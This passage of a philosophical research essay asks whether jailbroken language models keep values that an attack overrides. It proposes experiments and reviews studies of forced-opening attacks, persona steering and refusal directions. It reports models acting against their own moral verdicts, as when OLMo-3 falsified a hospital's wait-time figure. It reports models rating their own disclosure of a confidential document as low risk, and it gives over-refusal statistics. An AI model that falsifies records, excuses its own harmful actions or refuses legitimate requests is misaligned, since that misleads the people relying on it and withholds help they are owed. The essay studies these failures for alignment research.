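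The main danger is that the second probe would only detect refusal, since models normally refuse what they judge they shouldn't do. The training examples therefore need to include cases where the model's verdict doesn't match whether it refuses. Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) may have found many such cases in *Blind Refusal*. They had a language model generate 1,290 requests for help evading rules, most of which were unjust, absurd, illegitimate or open to a justified exception. In one request, the user was a journalist working under authoritarian censorship. Across 18 model configurations, the models refused 75.4% of the requests where the rule didn't deserve compliance, and in 57.5% of cases they engaged with the reason it didn't. A model can engage with that reason without concluding that it should help, so researchers would still have to ask for the verdict directly.

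There are also different kinds of refusal. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) found one direction for refusals due to lack of knowledge and another for refusals due to safety. Adding either direction generally made models refuse more, and the stated reasons differed between the two. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) found that steering against one direction cut refusals of harmful requests from 68% to 20%, while needless refusals of harmless requests overlapped with ordinary answers along that direction. A probe trained on one kind of refusal could easily miss another.

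Even if the model's judgment that a request is harmful persisted through the attack, it might not influence the answer. To test this, researchers would have to strengthen that judgment during the attack and check whether the model went back to refusing more often than after a random change of the same size.

### One state behind many kinds of conduct

If a model has values, they should affect more than its refusals. The same state should make it warn people, disapprove when others do harm, and avoid harm when it acts through software tools. Researchers could look for such a state using only one of these behaviours, then strengthen or weaken the state and measure the others. The override reading predicts that all the behaviours will shift. The dissociation reading predicts that refusal will shift but most of the other behaviours won't. If there is no unified self, different states should control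 different behaviours, or the connections between states and behaviours should change with the character the model is playing.

Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, ran this kind of experiment on four open models, with risk-taking in place of harm. They used two questionnaires to measure what the models said about themselves and two gambling tasks to measure what the models did. They counted an effect only if it was well outside the range that random directions produced.

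Directions built from descriptions of a risk-taking personality changed the questionnaire answers in 31 of 40 combinations of method, model and questionnaire, but changed behaviour in none of 40. Directions built from the models' own choices changed behaviour in all 16 combinations but changed self-description only weakly, and only 7% of the behavioural effect carried over from one gambling task to the other. Directions built from instructions to take risks seemed to change both, but only 32% of the effect on behaviour was left after the researchers removed simpler cues, such as a preference for larger quantities. By combining two directions with opposite signs, they could usually make a model describe itself as more cautious while it took more risks, or the reverse.

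If harm works like risk-taking, this would count against the override reading. Harm may work differently, because developers train models heavily on harm and hardly at all on gambling. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) found more unity in the moral domain. Steering moral concepts in 14 models also shifted their answers about personal values and political ideology in the directions expected from human psychology. But questionnaires about values and ideology collect self-reports, and Kocielnik and colleagues' results show why self-reports can't substitute for measuring behavior.

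Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Principled Under Pressure*, compared judgment with action without using a jailbreak. In one of 248 scenarios, a hospital will receive a bonus that saves three jobs if its average emergency wait is under 30 minutes, but the true average is 38. When asked what an employee called Dana should do, OLMo-3 said she should report the true figure. When told "You are Dana", it entered 29 minutes in 20 of 32 attempts. Every scenario also had a version without the incentive, to control for the change from "Dana" to "you" and for the model reasoning before it judged but not before it acted.

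In scenarios screened for pressure that affected it, OLMo-3 took an action it had judged wrong 19% of the time, compared with 10% in the versions without the incentive. The uncertainty range for the difference just reaches zero. A more sensitive measure, based on the probability the model gave each option, showed a smaller but clearer difference of 5.4 percentage points. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct also showed a gap. Neither Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct nor Tulu 3, which another developer trained from the same base weights as Llama, showed a detectable gap. So whether a model acts on its moral judgments seems to depend on later training.

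This is closer to weakness of will than most jailbreak results, because the model gives a verdict about what to do and then does something else. Reasoning about the stakes before acting also moved OLMo-3 and Llama back towards their verdicts, as it might a weak-willed person. But when following a written rule would harm an absent third party, the same reasoning still moved OLMo-3 towards the rule. Reasoning seems to push it towards stated rules even at the expense of the people those rules are supposed to protect.

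### Graver harm under the same pressure

One experiment would keep the attack the same and vary how harmful the request is. If a jailbroken model's values still influence its answer, it should comply less often as the harm gets worse, just as someone who gives in to pressure to tell a lie may still refuse to help with a murder. The dissociation reading predicts no such decline, because on that reading the harm signal has no effect during the attack.

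If compliance declined as the requested harm became more severe, that would count against only the dissociation reading, since competing tendencies without a unified self would also produce the decline. The no-unified-self reading makes a distinctive prediction only when a jailbreak installs a malicious character. In that case, compliance should stay level or even rise with severity.

Researchers would have to use an attack of moderate strength, because a model that always complies or always refuses can't show whether refusals increase with the severity of the harm. Safety training probably covers notorious harms more thoroughly than obscure ones, so a model may refuse them more often just because it was trained more on them. To control for this, researchers could keep the subject the same and change the consequences, for example by comparing a fraud that costs its victim ten dollars with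 one that costs a life's savings. Matching requests about honest transactions would show whether the model was merely reacting to large sums.

There is very little evidence on this yet. In Reblitz-Richardson's earlier study of refusal, OLMo-3 without a jailbreak refused 0%, 17%, 0% and 17% of requests at four increasing levels of severity. It refuses so rarely that an attack would have almost nothing to suppress. Llama gave a clearer result at one layer, where copying in the internal trace of more harmful content raised the refusal signal in 81% of 36 pairs of requests. Copying in the trace of less harmful content did not reliably lower the signal, apparently because refusal was already determined by that layer. Researchers should therefore vary severity in both directions and measure at several layers. The closest result under attack is Kwon's finding that, with a weaker forced opening,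 requests with higher harm readings were somewhat more likely to be refused.

### A character with inverted values

Researchers could also give the model a character who thinks it honourable to help poisoners and shameful to give gardening advice. The test includes gardening because an evil character's approval of poison is hard to distinguish from a weakening of the model's own aversion to it. Gardening advice is harmless, so if the model's evaluative signal marks it as objectionable, the signal must be tracking the character's values.

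Harm recognition alone can't separate the override and dissociation readings here, because both predict that the model will still recognize poison as dangerous. Measuring the verdict would be more informative, since the override reading predicts that the Assistant's verdict persists under the role, the dissociation reading predicts no verdict, and the no-unified-self reading predicts the character's verdict. The words describing the character might themselves affect the probe, so a control could use the same description in a conversation where someone else plays the part. Gilg and colleagues came closest to this experiment with an evil character whose preferences on harmful answers were the reverse of the Assistant's.

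Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, added a direction for a compliant persona to two open models. Llama-3.1-8B's refusal rate fell from 97% to 2%, although more than half of the resulting answers were incoherent or otherwise degenerate. Adding the refusal direction in early layers didn't restore refusal, but adding it in late layers restored up to 66%. Removing the persona direction restored 97%, while removing a random direction didn't restore any refusal. Zhong and Li conclude that the model still computes a refusal and that the persona blocks its expression.

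Removing the persona direction two layers after adding it restored 86%. This is more informative than the 97% restored by removing it at the same layer, which mostly undoes the intervention. A blocked refusal would be consistent with an Assistant that persists beneath the role, much as Sturgeon and colleagues found that prompted role-play barely changes what a model represents as true. It would be equally consistent with a disconnected habit of refusing. A compliant persona may also have no values of its own, rather than inverted ones.

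### After the pressure lifts

A person who acts against their values often regrets it afterwards. Researchers could let a jailbroken model write part of a harmful answer, remove the attack, and give the model a neutral turn to continue. They would record whether it stopped or disowned what it had written without being asked. For comparison, they would show it the same text attributed to another author.

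The override reading predicts that the model will disown its own answer, and more readily than it objects to someone else's. The dissociation reading predicts that it will usually carry on, or that it will object equally to both answers because both are harmful. On the no-unified-self reading, the result depends on whether the Assistant returns. If it does, it might treat the answer as someone else's.

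Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, tried a version in which they did ask. They used forced openings on ten open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, then asked each model whether it had meant to say what it said or whether it was an accident. Where the attack had changed the model's behaviour, the models said they had meant it 25.3% of the time on average. The main measure was the difference between two rates of claiming an answer:

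$$\Delta = P(\text{claim} \mid \text{no attack}) - P(\text{claim} \mid \text{forced opening})$$

Qwen3-14B had the largest gap, at 74.1 percentage points. It claimed 86.8% of its ordinary answers and 12.7% of those with a forced opening. The models with 3 or 4 billion parameters had little or no gap.

The models disowned about three-quarters of these answers, but this is weaker evidence of an overridden self than it looks. Someone else wrote the opening, so disowning that part is accurate, and the question didn't separate it from the part the model wrote. Most of the ordinary answers in this comparison were refusals, so the gap partly reflects a difference between safe and harmful text. When the researchers used harmless forced openings instead, the gap vanished in the Qwen models but not in the Gemma models. Qwen's disavowals therefore depended on harm, while Gemma's seemed to depend on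 something else, such as a mismatch with the request.

The disavowals also seem to come largely from the same mechanism as refusal. When Nguyen and colleagues removed the refusal direction from six models, the gap fell to nearly zero in all of them. Removing random directions also reduced the gap in some models, and in Qwen3-14B the reduction was about as large. If disowning an answer is mostly a delayed refusal, it adds little evidence beyond the fact that the model refuses without a jailbreak.

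In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested trivial preferences, such as indie games or blockbusters, to avoid confounding the results with harm. They inserted text that argued against a model's usual choice and let the model continue. When the text was inserted into its reasoning, Claude Opus 4.5 returned to its usual choice 48.6% of the time without being asked to reconsider. When asked about the text, it recognized insertions that opposed its preferences in 9% to 35% of cases, depending on where they appeared, and it never flagged its own text as inserted. Across models, recognizing the inserted text and returning to the usual choice were almost uncorrelated (0.08). A style unusual for the model mainly affected recognition, while an unusual preference mainly affected whether it returned to its usual choice.

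A model can return to its own preference without realizing that anyone interfered. This mildly supports the override reading, though a preference about games isn't a moral value. The evidence on misconduct is harder to interpret. Claude Opus 4.5 disowned 88% of transcripts in which an AI had behaved badly, but the researchers had no comparable transcripts of its own misconduct, so they couldn't tell how often it would disown those too. A model may disown something because it reflects badly on the author, since in coding tasks GPT-5.2 and Gemini were more likely to claim successful work as their own than failed work.

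The comparison with another author also needs care. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, asked ten models to rate the risk or correctness of actions. The models often rated the same action as safer when it appeared in their own earlier turn than when a user presented it. In one simulation, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of disclosing a confidential document at 9 or 10 out of 10 when a user presented the action, and at 0 when it had disclosed the document itself. The bias was strongest for actions the model had actually produced, and telling it that it was the author had little effect. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) did find effects from labels, but their direction depended on the quality the models were rating.

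Researchers should therefore vary whose turn the text appears in, and measure how much this changes the model's judgments of both harmful and harmless text. If a model condemns its own harmful answer more readily than another author's, despite generally judging its own work leniently, that would be strong evidence of something like regret.

### Whether self-reports track anything

A model's disavowal is evidence about its values only if its self-reports depend on the relevant internal state. There is good evidence that some self-reports do depend on internal states. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers inserted an out-of-place word into a model's response and asked whether the model had meant to say it. By default, the model called the word an accident. When the researchers added the concept behind the word to the model's earlier activations,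 the model called the word intentional.

*From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) replaced the model's stored record of the topic it was going to write about. A mismatched record made the model more likely to report that its own freely written answer had been started for it, and a record that matched inserted text made it less likely to notice the insertion. The model seems to compare what it had planned to say with what the text contains.

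The model's report is more than a guess from reading the conversation, but it draws on a record of what the model planned, not what it values. A speaker can truthfully say "I didn't mean to say that" about a slip of the tongue they don't object to. The report can also be wrong if something interferes with the record, as a jailbreak may well do.

The wording of the question makes a large difference too. When asked whether anyone had tampered with their responses, Nguyen and colleagues' larger Qwen models nearly always answered no, even though someone had and the same models often described the responses as accidents. Training models to answer the "did you mean it" question correctly improved their answers to that question but not to the tampering question, and it made most of the models more vulnerable to forced openings. Researchers therefore have to establish the connection between a report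 and an internal state separately for each question. Nobody has yet done this for "I judged that I should not have written that", the report the override reading depends on.

### Before there is an Assistant

If a base model already has the harm signal, the signal can't have started out as the Assistant's judgment. That would fit the dissociation reading. It could also be compatible with the override reading, since people build their values on capacities they had earlier, such as noticing pain. But a defender of the override reading would then have to identify something that later training added, such as a judgment against helping that is based on recognizing the harm.

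In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained harm probes on four base models, using XSTest's pairs of harmful and harmless questions with similar alarming words. The probes ranked a harmful question above a harmless one 88% to 93% of the time, compared with 73% for the best classifier that saw only the text. Without any changes, the probes worked about equally well on chat models made from those base models, so the chat models keep a good deal of what their base models represent.

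On a different collection, the probes' advantage over the text-only classifier shrank to between 3 and 20 percentage points. The probes also flagged 29% to 42% of harmless requests that sounded harmful, against at most 3% of ordinary instructions. The base models therefore partly represent whether a request sounds harmful. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) also found that probes easily separated harmful from harmless prompts in a base model and its safety-trained versions. But the two kinds of prompt came from different collections, so the probes may have detected which collection a prompt came from.

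Refusal also seems to begin in the base model in some models but not others. *Base LLMs refuse too*, a 2024 forum post, reported that base models refused 48% of harmful requests and 3% of harmless ones. In a Qwen and a Gemma model, further training strengthened an existing refusal direction. The evidence from LLaMA 1, whose training data predates ChatGPT, suggested the opposite, so newer base models may have learned to refuse partly from chatbots' refusals in their training data. In OLMo-3, Reblitz-Richardson found that the moral representation had almost reached its final pretraining form before safety training, which then rotated it by about 40 degrees. The refusal direction was mostly new, with a cosine similarity of 0.155 to its nearest counterpart in the base model.

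In a comment on *Base LLMs refuse too*, one of the post's authors reported that Pythia 12B, an older base model, refused 13% of harmful requests in a bare dialogue. When the prompt described a helpful and polite assistant, it refused all of them, though often incompetently. We would expect this if refusing is something a certain kind of character does.

A better version of the experiment would test for verdicts as well as harm recognition. Researchers could place the same request in a safety manual and in a villain's diary, then compare what changes inside the base model. If harm recognition stays the same while the verdict changes with the implied writer, the base model has knowledge of harm but no values of its own. Researchers could then repeat the measurements after each stage of training to see whether a verdict appears that no longer depends on the writer. Such a verdict would be the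 best evidence that training had created an evaluative self, and its absence would favour the other two readings. The comparison with the base model matters because Kwon found that forced openings steer base models too, so behaviour under attack may owe little to safety training.

### The predictions side by side

| Experiment | Override | Dissociation | No unified self |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate harm from "I should not" | Both signals persist as the model complies | Only harm recognition persists | The verdict depends on the character |
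| Change one internal state | Refusal, warnings, ratings and choices change together | Refusal changes, and little else | Different states control different behaviours |
| Make the harm worse | Compliance falls | Compliance stays level | Compliance falls if tendencies compete, but not under a malicious character |
| Invert the character's values | The Assistant's verdict persists | Harm recognition persists without a verdict | The verdict becomes the character's |
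| Lift the pressure | The model disowns its own answer more readily than another author's | It carries on, or objects equally to both | It objects if the Assistant returns |
| Examine the base model | Training adds a stable verdict | Training only connects recognition to refusal | Verdicts vary with the implied writer, before and after training |

### How far one result should move us

Suppose a jailbroken model disowns its answer unprompted once the attack ends. Bayes' rule gives the new probability of each reading. Multiply the probability it had before by how likely it made the result, then divide by the total for all the readings:

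$$P(R \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid R)\,P(R)}{\sum_i P(E \mid R_i)\,P(R_i)}$$

This example uses invented numbers and treats the three readings as exclusive, although the dissociation and no-unified-self readings can both be true. Each reading starts with a probability of one third. The probability of an unprompted disavowal is 0.8 on the override reading, 0.2 on the dissociation reading and 0.5 on the no-unified-self reading, so its overall probability is (0.8 + 0.2 + 0.5)/3 = 0.5. If the model disavows unprompted, the probability of the override reading rises to (0.8/3)/0.5 = 0.53, that of the dissociation reading falls to 0.13, and that of the no-unified-self reading stays at 0.33.

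The result is strong evidence against dissociation, because it was four times as likely under override. It distinguishes override from the no-unified-self reading much less well, with a likelihood ratio of only 1.6 to 1.

Now suppose the model had objected just as readily to the same text from another author. A model that objects to any harmful text will probably object to its own, whichever reading is true, so the probabilities of the disavowal under the three readings might be 0.9, 0.85 and 0.9. Starting again from one third each, the probabilities of the readings become 0.34, 0.32 and 0.34. The disavowal, which had seemed to make the override reading the most likely, is now almost useless for choosing between them.

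Researchers also can't treat the six experiments as independent. If disavowing an answer relies on the refusal direction, as Nguyen and colleagues' results suggest, a disavowal and a recovered refusal may be the same evidence counted twice.

### The part that no experiment settles

If researchers ran all six experiments on one model, they might find that a single internal state affects its refusals, warnings and ratings of other people's conduct, but affects its choices in agent tasks only half as strongly. The state might persist in most roles and disappear in a few. One philosopher could say that the model has a loosely organized self, which some jailbreaks override. Another could say that it has a collection of related dispositions and no self. Another experiment wouldn't resolve their disagreement, because they accept all the same measurements but differ about how much integration a self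 requires.

Any standard of integration should apply to people too, and people are not perfectly integrated. Kocielnik and colleagues cite research showing that people's risk-taking varies from one area of life to another and only partly reflects a general tendency. A standard strict enough to exclude the imagined model might also exclude many people, while a very loose one might include a company whose written policies guide all its departments.

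The right standard may also depend on why we are asking. For predicting what a model will do, it could be enough that one state affects most of its behaviour most of the time. Blaming the model for a harmful answer, or feeling sorry that someone made it give one, seems to require more.
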